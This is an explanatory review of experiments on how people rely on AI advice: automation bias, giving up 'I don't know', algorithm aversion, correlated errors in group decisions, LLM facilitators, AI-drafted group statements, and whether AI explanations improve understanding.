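Shaw and Nave define *cognitive surrender* as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Their experiments give stronger evidence that people adopted the AI's answers than that they did so with little scrutiny. The experiments recorded the answers people gave, and a participant who studied the AI's explanation and found it convincing would give the same answer as one who copied it without thinking. Shaw and Nave also accept that deferring to a better judge can be sensible.

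### Giving up "I don't know"

People who weigh an answer can decide they don't know enough to give one. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI's answer is available. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details a language model was unlikely to have read about, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

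Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first four experiments, participants with access to AI chose whether to consult it, but in the last experiment the AI's answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No money at stake: declined without AI | Declined with AI | Money at stake: declined without AI | Declined with AI |
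|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes at each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI's answer always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with AI gave more answers, but far fewer were right. When no money was at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with AI across the experiments that measured accuracy. In the second experiment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

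The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports similar numbers as though they came from a single comparison. The fall in refusals from 44% to 3% comes from experiment 1b, the accuracy figures come from several pooled experiments, and the confidence figures come from experiment 2.

Some participants must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In the third experiment without money, for example, people working alone declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. If the AI had only turned declined questions into wrong answers, the share of right answers would have stayed at 28%.

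Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people couldn't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know the AI was unreliable. If you have no idea what colour a turtle is and a generally capable system tells you, repeating its answer is reasonable, especially when a mistake has no consequences. People with an encyclopaedia would also say "I don't know" less often. Giving up what you remember, or being very confident about an answer you haven't checked, is harder to defend.

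The experiments with money are stronger evidence. A right answer earned as much as a wrong one lost, so answering made money on average only if the answer was more than 50% likely to be right. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 36 cents over six questions. People without AI lost about 3 cents.

The researchers haven't tested whether refusals vanish in the same way when the AI is usually right. They tried the questions on three newer models, which often answered correctly, but all three failed the hardest question.

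### What strengthens or weakens the effect

*Time pressure* has had mixed effects. The pathology experts had to finish half of their readings within ten seconds. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate was 0.41 without the time limit and 0.48 with it. The experts gave up right answers 19 times in 280 readings in each condition. Their estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, but there were too few cases to be sure of the difference.

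In a second experiment by Shaw and Nave, a 30-second limit made people less accurate. But when they opened the chat, they followed wrong advice about as often as people without a limit (72% of the time, compared with 75%). People in a hurry may be more tempted to copy an AI's answer, but they also have less time to ask for it.

A heavy *workload* has clearer effects on monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links poor monitoring of automation to other tasks competing for attention. A radiologist with one scan on the screen has fewer distractions than a pilot, but may still find the AI difficult to check. Counting every tumour cell in an image, for example, would take too long for routine work.

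*Expertise* seems to protect people from some errors more than others. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues and in the pathology study, more experienced experts relied less on the AI. But in Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis, the most skilled readers found fewer difficult cancers with the software than without it. Experts may be better at rejecting a wrong suggestion that they can compare with the image, but no better at noticing when the software has missed something.

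People check more when something is at stake. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants asked for advice less often when they could win or lose money, and got more questions right if they had access to AI. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who earned money for right answers and immediately learned whether each answer was right rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. They also followed correct advice slightly more often (92% compared with 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad. Even so, they followed most of the wrong answers they read.

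People got the reward and the feedback together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The feedback may have mattered because it showed people that the AI could be wrong. An AI's record does seem to affect how people use it. In Skitka's study, students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. But this doesn't show that distrust made them careful, because students who notice more errors will both report more and follow fewer.

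These experiments mostly compare individuals in short sessions. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also consider a system's technical design and the organisation that uses it. For instance, a hospital that buys an AI and then expects its radiologists to read twice as many scans may encourage them to check less, and a half-hour experiment with volunteers would not reveal this.

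### People also reject good advice

The opposite tendency, a reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it err, is well documented and is called *algorithm aversion*. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make predictions, including some mistakes, were less willing to choose it than people who hadn't, even though it was more accurate than they were.

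The knee radiologists in the previous section likewise rejected the AI's correct advice far more often than they accepted its wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues also found that their experts were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimates, and concluded that automation bias was not the main bias in their study.

One explanation for both patterns is that people defend answers they have already given, and adopt an AI's answer more readily when they have none. The knee radiologists had just committed to a diagnosis when they saw the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about a puzzle, and many of the people answering film questions had no answer to defend. These studies can't show whether the explanation is right, because they differ in too many other ways, including the participants' expertise and the kind of AI.

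Giving an AI's answer a lot of weight isn't necessarily a bias. If an expert and an AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the expert should give both estimates equal weight. The experts studied by Rosbach and colleagues came close to this, giving the AI's estimates a weight of 0.44 and their own first estimates 0.55. Most people give advice less weight, usually moving only about 30% of the way towards it. Rosbach and colleagues attribute the AI's influence to anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards a number they have seen. The experts also moved towards the AI when its estimates were poor, though not as far, and this is better evidence of bias than the weights are.

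Someone who follows every piece of wrong advice can still be using the best policy available. Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree on 32% of the questions, and the AI is right in 89% of those disagreements. If she can't tell in which disagreements the AI is wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time. An experimenter who looked only at the AI's mistakes would find that she accepted all of them.

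She cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The difference between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice is therefore more informative than the second figure alone. That difference was 13 percentage points in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, and about 35 in the third when people received rewards and feedback.

### Why these experiments can't give the rate of harm

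To find out how often an AI makes people's answers worse, we need to know how often it is wrong, how often people would have been right in those cases, and how often they then give up the right answer. Experimenters choose how often the AI is wrong. It was wrong on about half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles and nearly all of the film questions, because with a lower error rate the experimenters would have needed far more participants to observe enough mistakes.

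For example, suppose an AI is wrong on 5% of scans, a radiologist would have read 70% of those correctly on her own, and she gives up her correct answer in 40% of such cases. The AI then makes 1.4% of all her readings wrong that would have been right (0.05 × 0.7 × 0.4). If it were wrong on half of the scans and nothing else changed, that figure would be 14%. The net effect also depends on how many of her mistakes the AI corrects.

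Whether an aid helps overall depends on how often it fails. In the flight simulation, the aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. Students with the aid handled about half as many of those 12 correctly as students without it, but they did better across all 100. If their habits had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall only if it had failed on about 20% of events. Even in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the AI were right on about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. At the same rates, access would have done more harm than good only if the AI had been wrong on more than about 64% of the puzzles.

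Those break-even points are only illustrative, because people's habits would probably change. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right that people check less when an aid rarely fails, people might miss a larger share of its mistakes in ordinary use than in an experiment. A doctor also has more to lose than someone answering a question about a cartoon turtle, so she might check more. Real mistakes may also differ from those in the experiment. Shaw and Nave planted the errors that people were already inclined to make, whereas some real errors are obvious and others are almost impossible to spot.

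### Failing to notice an error

Most of these experiments resemble the planted-error test of understanding. Many people failed it, but often because they didn't use an ability they had. Skitka's students without the aid handled almost all of the 12 critical events correctly, so students like them could read the gauges. Similarly, the pathologists who gave up a right answer had got it right two weeks earlier, although some may have been lucky.

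A radiologist who accepts a false alert might therefore understand tumours well but not have used that understanding to judge the alert. The result for the patient is the same as if she lacked the understanding, but the difference matters to a hospital deciding whether its staff need more training or more time.

The film questions test only whether people recognise the limits of their knowledge, since knowing the colour of a turtle doesn't require understanding. None of these experiments tested whether people could say what would change an answer or handle a similar case later without the AI.

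The pilots' accounts of their own decisions are relevant to the source test, which asks where a person's reasons came from. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots tended to "remember" signs of a problem that they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A radiologist might likewise describe a spiky edge and believe she had seen it, when she had only read about it in the AI's message.

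## What happens when a group of people decides with an AI?

People often give important decisions to a group, partly because several people should make fewer mistakes than one. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this is true. Suppose three radiologists judge whether a scan shows cancer, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. All three are right on 34.3% of scans (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and exactly two are right on another 44.1% (3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3), so the majority is right on 78.4%. With five radiologists the figure is 83.7%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

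This is Condorcet's *jury theorem*, which applies to judges who are each right more than half the time and who err independently. If each of the three were right only 40% of the time, the majority would do worse, at about 35%. The theorem concerns only votes, so the judges don't have to talk to one another or share any reasons.

### One adviser behind many votes

If five radiologists all copy the same AI, the hospital has five votes but only one judgement. Partial copying does nearly as much damage, and a standard formula shows why:

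effective number of votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between any two of their votes. The result is the number of independent votes whose average would vary by chance as much as the average of the actual votes. Five people whose votes have a correlation of 0.5 count as 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67 independent votes. At that correlation, a hundred people count as 1.98 votes, and no number of people can count as more than two.

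Partial dependence on an AI is enough to produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose the AI is also right 70% of the time, and each radiologist copies it on a random 71% of scans and judges the rest herself. Any two radiologists then both copy it on about half of the scans, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The majority of the five is right on about 71% of scans, compared with 83.7% if they all judged alone. Each radiologist is still right 70% of the time, so an experiment that tested them one by one would show no harm from the AI.

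A more accurate AI can still help the group. If it is right 90% of the time and the radiologists copy it just as often, their majority is right on about 90% of scans. That is better than five radiologists without an AI, but the hospital could get the same accuracy from the AI alone. The hospital would do better to collect the five votes before anyone sees the AI's answer, and then follow the AI unless at least four of the five disagree with it. If all the errors are unrelated, this rule is right on 92.5% of scans.

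*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used the same AI advice to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the AI more than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, although a group might be expected to catch more mistakes because only one member has to notice. The groups were, however, more confident when they overturned the AI's mistakes. The study measured accuracy, reliance, and how well people understood the AI, which is different from understanding why a particular defendant might reoffend.

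### Physicians and language models voting together

The arithmetic above assumes that errors are either unrelated or related in a simple way. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured how they are related in practice. They took 2,133 written cases and 40,762 physicians' answers from an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis, then gave the cases to five large language models. Physicians could enter one diagnosis or a ranked list, while each model had to give a ranked list of five.

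The researchers then merged the lists by a rule, without discussion. A diagnosis scores 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The rule multiplies each score by a weight that reflects how accurate the physician or model behind that list was on other cases, then adds up the results for each diagnosis. Suppose a physician with a weight of 1 ranks pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a model with a weight of 1.2 ranks the clot first and pneumonia third. Pneumonia scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 and the clot scores 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, so the clot comes first on the joint list.

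Combining one physician with one model gave better results than either alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group's diagnoses more than adding another physician did. The models were mostly more accurate than the average physician, so this gain depended on physicians and models making different mistakes. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model, and an individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases.

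The models agreed with one another on a first diagnosis much more often than they agreed with physicians, and the difference was especially large when both parties were wrong. A hospital that consults five models should therefore not count them as five independent opinions. Together, the five models listed the right diagnosis in their top five more often than any single model did, but they put it first only about as often as the best model alone.

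Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they measured as a likely upper limit for ordinary practice, because the models are now old and the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value. The study measured only accuracy. The physicians never saw the models' answers, and the merged list contains no reasons. If a patient asks why the clot ranks above pneumonia, the only explanation available from the rule is the sum.

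### Seeing what the others think

Members of a real group usually learn one another's opinions before they decide. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how this affects their estimates. They asked 144 students, in groups of 12, factual questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. Each student answered every question five times. Between answers, the students saw either nothing, the group's average, or every member's estimate, depending on the question. They earned money for accurate estimates, but not for agreeing with one another.

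Seeing other people's estimates made the students more confident and their estimates much more alike, but it didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate.

To see how people can converge without the group improving, suppose the true number is 100 and two people guess 80 and 130. Their average is 105. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 103 and 107. Both people are now much closer to the truth, but their average is still 105. The general rule, with every quantity squared, is:

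error of the average = average error of the individuals − diversity of their estimates

In the example, the individuals' average squared error falls from 650 to 29, diversity falls from 625 to 4, and the squared error of the average stays at 25. Anyone who asks these two people for advice may be worse off than before. Their first guesses lay on either side of the truth and were far enough apart to suggest caution. The revised guesses are close together and both too high, so 105 looks more certain than it should.

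Social influence doesn't always have this effect. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed and how centralised the influence is. An AI that every member consults is an extreme case of centralised influence, although these experiments involved only people influencing each other.

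Members can also tell one another how sure they are. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two displays, each for less than a tenth of a second. One display contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest, and each person had to say which. If the partners disagreed, they discussed it and settled on a joint answer.

The results fitted a model in which the two people share only their confidence. If s₁ and s₂ measure how sensitive each person is to small differences in contrast, the model predicts:

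sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) ÷ √2

Two people who each have a sensitivity of 1 reach 1.41 together. But if their sensitivities are 1 and 0.3, the pair reaches only 0.92, which is worse than the better person alone. The pair gains only if the weaker person has more than about 41% of the stronger person's sensitivity. Below that, a weaker person who feels sure gets more influence than what she saw justifies.

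In the first experiment, 15 pairs of similar ability did better than their better member. In the second, Bahrami and colleagues secretly made the displays harder to see for one person at a time, and the pairs no longer reliably beat the better member. Most pairs whose abilities were further apart than the model's limit did worse than their better member. Pairs gained from talking even if nobody told them the right answers, but they gained nothing if they could exchange only their choices.

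The discussion may not have been necessary. Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* points out that someone could get the same benefit by taking the more confident person's answer. The gain is therefore evidence that people's confidence was informative, not that either person came to understand what the other had seen.

An AI could make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they are right. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. If one committee member has consulted a chatbot and another has not, a committee that trusts the more confident member may be trusting the chatbot without knowing it.

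### Facts that only one member knows

Talking ought to help most when people know different things. But groups often fail to share what they know, as Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, found when they gave each member of a group only some of the facts about several candidates. They used what psychologists call a *hidden profile*, in which each member's own facts favour the wrong option and only the combined facts reveal the right one. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives a small example with three members and two candidates, A and B:

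| Information | Who has it before the discussion |
|---|---|
| One point in favour of A | All three members |
| Three more points in favour of A | A different member knows each one |
| Three points in favour of B | All three members |

In one example of a hidden profile, every member of a group knows two points in favour of A and three in favour of B, so they all start out preferring B. But between them, they know four points in favour of A. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 83% of groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did with a hidden profile.

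Part of the reason is that more people can mention a widely known fact. If each of three members has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know comes up 78% of the time, compared with 40% for a fact that only one knows. People also prefer to mention facts that support the option they already favour. The pattern is common. *How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) reports a meta-analysis of 72 studies and 4,795 groups in which members spent most of their time on information they already shared.

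An AI might help by drawing out facts that members haven't shared. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three cities to host a sporting event, with ten facts about each city. When all pros and cons counted equally, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2, but Myloria scored higher on each member's own fact sheet. Some groups had no help, and others had a written reminder to share information, a human facilitator, or the language model GPT-4o as facilitator. The model was given none of these facts. Every 90 seconds it sent the group a message, often asking a quiet member to contribute.

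The AI got people to share more. Groups with the AI mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. Every member contributed something new in 61% of groups with the AI, compared with 39% of groups without it. Yet only 23% of groups with the AI chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of groups without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

Many groups had the facts they needed but didn't draw the right conclusion from them, and drawing that conclusion is one of the abilities on Hills's list. If the groups with the AI had simply added up the pros and cons they mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, the best city. So at least 40% of these groups said enough to identify the best city but picked another. This comparison is a little unfair, because someone who cares much more about transport than humidity needn't count every fact equally.

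Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with a different design. They asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post, and told them that the best was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone saw and two that only they saw, so each group had ten ratings per candidate in total.

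In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After each new message, it scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member, or argue for another candidate. If the highest score was above 70 out of 100, it sent that kind of message. In some groups, every member saw these messages, while in others each member had a private facilitator. The model had no access to the ratings or the right answer.

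All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without AI (33%), 26 of the 46 with a shared facilitator (57%), and 26 of the 46 with private facilitators (57%).

This measure combines accuracy with agreement, because a group failed if even one of its three members didn't choose the best candidate. The AI raised the odds of a unanimous vote to more than four times those of the other groups. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the third member of groups where two had already chosen the best candidate. That would still help a committee that needs a unanimous decision, but it wouldn't mean that groups found the right answer more often.

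The groups also didn't need all the facts to succeed. Those with a shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. At that average, at most 18 of these 46 groups could have mentioned all six, but 26 chose the best candidate, so at least eight did so without hearing all six. With private facilitators, the increase in facts mentioned was too small to distinguish from chance, yet accuracy was just as high as with a shared one. Córdova and colleagues suggest that private facilitators may help people act correctly on more limited knowledge.

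It is hard to say why only one of the two experiments improved decisions. Córdova and colleagues used a newer model that chose when to speak, and they gave people a clear rule for judging which option was best. Their group members also began by preferring different options, so they had a reason to share what they knew. In Alsobay and colleagues' experiment, all the members began by preferring the same wrong option. That is a harder problem, and perhaps a more realistic one for a committee whose members have all asked the same chatbot.

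Both experiments measured accuracy, agreement and the sharing of facts. Participants answered survey questions about the workload, the group and the facilitator, but not about why the chosen option was best or what new fact would change their minds. One participant wrote that the AI "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did", which describes how the conversation felt to that person. An examiner could learn more by changing two of the ratings and asking each member separately whether the group's choice should change.

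### An AI that argues against the group

Córdova and colleagues' facilitator sometimes acted as a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against a view so that others have to defend it. In an earlier experiment, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI and had a language model argue against either the recommendation or the majority's view. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely on it more appropriately.

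An AI that plays devil's advocate may also make it easier for junior people to disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member of a group said that with the AI present, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But the junior members said its effect on decisions was subtle, and one thought it a waste of energy if the outcome would be the same.

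*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a system that goes further. A member who disagrees with the majority can privately send an objection to the AI, which then includes it in its own messages to the group. This protects a junior doctor who is afraid to contradict a consultant. But it also makes the source test harder to pass, because the consultant can't tell whether the objection came from a colleague who has examined the patient or from a model that would have objected to any majority. So she might dismiss a good objection or take a routine one too seriously.

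The value of a devil's advocate depends on what people do with its objections. A model that argues against every emerging consensus will argue against correct ones too, so its objections are no evidence that the group is wrong. The group has to judge the argument itself, which takes some understanding of the case. If members give in to an argument because it is fluent, they are still deferring instead of judging for themselves.

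### A conclusion that no member accepts

Even if everyone shares all the facts and votes sincerely, a group can adopt a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose a hospital will extend its new booking system only if the system works, the hospital can afford it, and the staff can run it. A manager, a finance officer and an AI each give their view:

| | It works | It is affordable | Staff can run it | Extend it? |
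|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | yes | yes | no | no |
| Finance officer | yes | no | yes | no |
| AI | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each of the three rejects a different condition and therefore opposes the extension, but each condition still has majority support. If the hospital compiles its report by voting on the conditions one at a time, it will report that all three hold and recommend the extension. The report would be well reasoned and consistent, but nobody involved would believe its conclusion, whereas the three doctors who recommended a biopsy for different reasons all agreed on the biopsy.

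The two people agree that the system works but are split on the cost and the staffing, so neither condition would have a majority without the AI. The AI's votes settle both questions, which leads the group to a recommendation that the AI opposes.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from the members, treats all members alike, and treats every statement the same way. A group has to give something up. For instance, it can vote on the conditions and accept whatever follows from them, or vote on the conclusion and have no agreed reason for it.

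The report could be correct even though nobody believes it. Suppose each of the three judges is right about each condition 70% of the time, independently. If all three conditions hold, the group approves the extension 48% of the time when it votes on each condition, compared with 27% when it votes only on the conclusion. But if exactly one condition is false, the group wrongly approves the extension 13% of the time when it votes on each condition, compared with 6% when it votes only on the conclusion. Which method is better depends on how often the conditions hold and how serious each kind of mistake is.

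The hospital can't learn from either method who could defend the recommendation. The manager may understand staffing very well, and the finance officer may understand the budget just as well. But if the board asks the manager why the system should expand, she has to argue that the staff can run it, which she doesn't believe. A hospital could easily produce such a report without noticing, for example by asking an AI to collect comments on each section of a draft and rewrite each section to match the majority. To catch the problem, someone has to ask the members whether they accept the conclusion as well as the sections.

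### Statements drafted by an AI

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked people about the whole text. They built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, for groups who disagree about social and political questions. Each participant writes an opinion, and the AI uses these to draft statements for the group. The participants then criticise a draft, and the AI revises it.

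In a study of 5,734 people by Tessler and colleagues, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. People often changed their views during the process. Groups were less divided after the AI's mediation, but not after members had only read one another's opinions.

Because people judged the statement as a whole, they could, unlike the manager and the finance officer, object to a conclusion that none of them accepted. The study's main results are about approval and agreement. The political questions had no answer key, so the study could not measure accuracy the way Zöller and colleagues could for diagnoses.

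It is less clear whether the participants understood one another better. Someone might move towards the group's statement because it contains an argument she had never considered, or because it is well written and she assumes everyone else supports it. She would give it the same rating in either case. The students in Lorenz and colleagues' study also moved closer together after seeing only numbers.

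The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that there has been relatively little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the experiment, recommends that AI strengthen the human and relational parts of deliberation. One way to check whether AI does this would be to take the statement away after the discussion and ask each participant to explain the best argument of someone who had disagreed with her. That person could then say whether the explanation was right.

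## Do an AI's explanations help people understand its contribution?

An AI that recommends a biopsy can usually also give a reason, such as "the mass has a spiky edge". This explanation may not help the radiologist. The edge may have had nothing to do with the AI's output, or she may be unable to use the information, for example to work out when the AI would have recommended no biopsy. A *faithful explanation* avoids the first problem because it reports what actually produced the output, but it can still have the second.

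Some programs highlight the parts of a scan, or the words in a text, that most affected the answer. Others list how much each fact counted, and a language model can write out its reasons in sentences. Experimenters have usually tested whether such explanations change people's decisions or confidence, and less often whether they improve people's understanding.

### Feeling that you understand

People overrate how well they understand even everyday objects such as zips. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who taught participants to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood 48 things, including zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that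 required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. It is much harder to tell whether you can fully explain how a zip works than whether you know the capital of Peru. People who can name the parts of a device also tend to assume that they know how the parts work together.

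When people rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain it, the size of the drop may not measure the gap in their knowledge of that device. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that trying to explain an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of understanding. Trying to explain anything may make people more modest about their knowledge in general.

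Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had read an AI's explanations. Participants played private lenders on a website where a program estimated each applicant's risk of failing to repay. A table showed 16 applicants at a time, with red shading on facts that raised the estimate and blue on facts that lowered it. For one applicant, having three or more dependants lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%.

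These figures were *Shapley values*, which divide a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose a program estimates the risk at 32% given no information about an applicant, 42% given only that she has a bad credit record, 32% given only that she is self-employed, and 62% given both. The credit record adds 10 points if it is included first and 30 if it is included second, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Self-employment adds 0 or 20 points, so its value is 10. Together they account for the full rise of 30 points.

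A lender could easily conclude from this that self-employment adds 10 points to anyone's risk, although by itself it adds nothing. The explanation's arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how the two facts interact. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found a similar problem in another experiment, where people were likely to misinterpret explanations that were true and easy to follow. They were worse at recognising what an explanation left unspecified when the program seemed simple.

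Chromik and colleagues asked people to rate how well they understood the lending program at several points in the study. A moderator supervised 40 participants by video, and another 107 worked online unsupervised.

| Stage | Supervised: average rating out of 7 | Online: average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
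| After writing an account of how the program works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood more. Writing an account clearly lowered people's ratings of their understanding only in the supervised group, who spent almost 11 minutes on it. The online group spent less than 7 minutes and stayed confident until they saw their results, when 67% of them lowered their rating. So asking people to explain themselves may do little to lower their confidence if they are allowed to answer quickly.

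### Predicting the AI's next answer

This experiment mostly tested *forward simulation*, in which a person sees a new case and predicts what the AI will answer. In six of the eight questions, people placed the program's estimate for a new applicant in one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they chose which of three applicants the program would rate as the highest or lowest risk. Someone guessing would average about 1.9 correct answers (6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3). The supervised group averaged 2.85 and the online group 2.66.

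Both groups therefore did better than chance, but only by about one question in eight. Even that may not be due to the explanations, because participants took the test only after seeing them and might have learned as much from the estimates alone.

Forward simulation is a useful measure because it doesn't depend on how well people feel they understand. It works like the changed-case test, except that the questions are about the AI rather than the patient. A good score therefore shows at most that someone understands the AI.

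Correctly predicting an accurate AI's answers doesn't necessarily show that a person understands it. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and make unrelated errors. If she always predicts that the AI will agree with her, she will be right 82% of the time (81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong), even if she knows nothing about how it works. A good test of an explanation should therefore include cases that the AI gets wrong, and compare people who have seen explanations with people who have seen only answers.

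### Explanations that win agreement

People often follow an AI's wrong advice when it comes without an explanation. An explanation might help them spot the mistake, since an argument for a wrong answer should contain a flaw.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested this by asking people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and to answer logical reasoning questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the reasoning questions. About 100 people took part under each set of conditions.

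On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of its answer reached 88%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks.

This average combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the reasoning questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right on 84 of 100 reviews, a loss of just over five percentage points on the 16 it gets wrong cancels a gain of one point on the other 84. An explanation can therefore make the AI's mistakes noticeably harder to catch without changing overall accuracy.

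The book reviews showed the opposite result. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw its explanation were about five points more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. The AI made most of these mistakes on reviews that people found easy, and participants learned after each review whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that people noticed the AI's obvious errors and began to rely on it less.

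Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out the most convincing phrases in each review by hand and used them to argue for both answers when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly increase accuracy either. People still liked these explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them said that the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that chose between two systems by asking its staff which one helped more could easily pay for explanations that don't make its staff more accurate.

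Current language models can show their reasoning at length before they answer. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how seeing this reasoning affects people who know something the AI doesn't. They asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined whether hiring them was right. Personality fit mattered most. Each extra point multiplied the odds that "hire" was right by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

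For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI both saw only education and experience. For the next 20, people also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. For each candidate, people decided on their own, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Depending on their group, they saw the recommendation alone, with brief reasoning, or with longer reasoning that reached the same conclusion in three ways.

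| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the person knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
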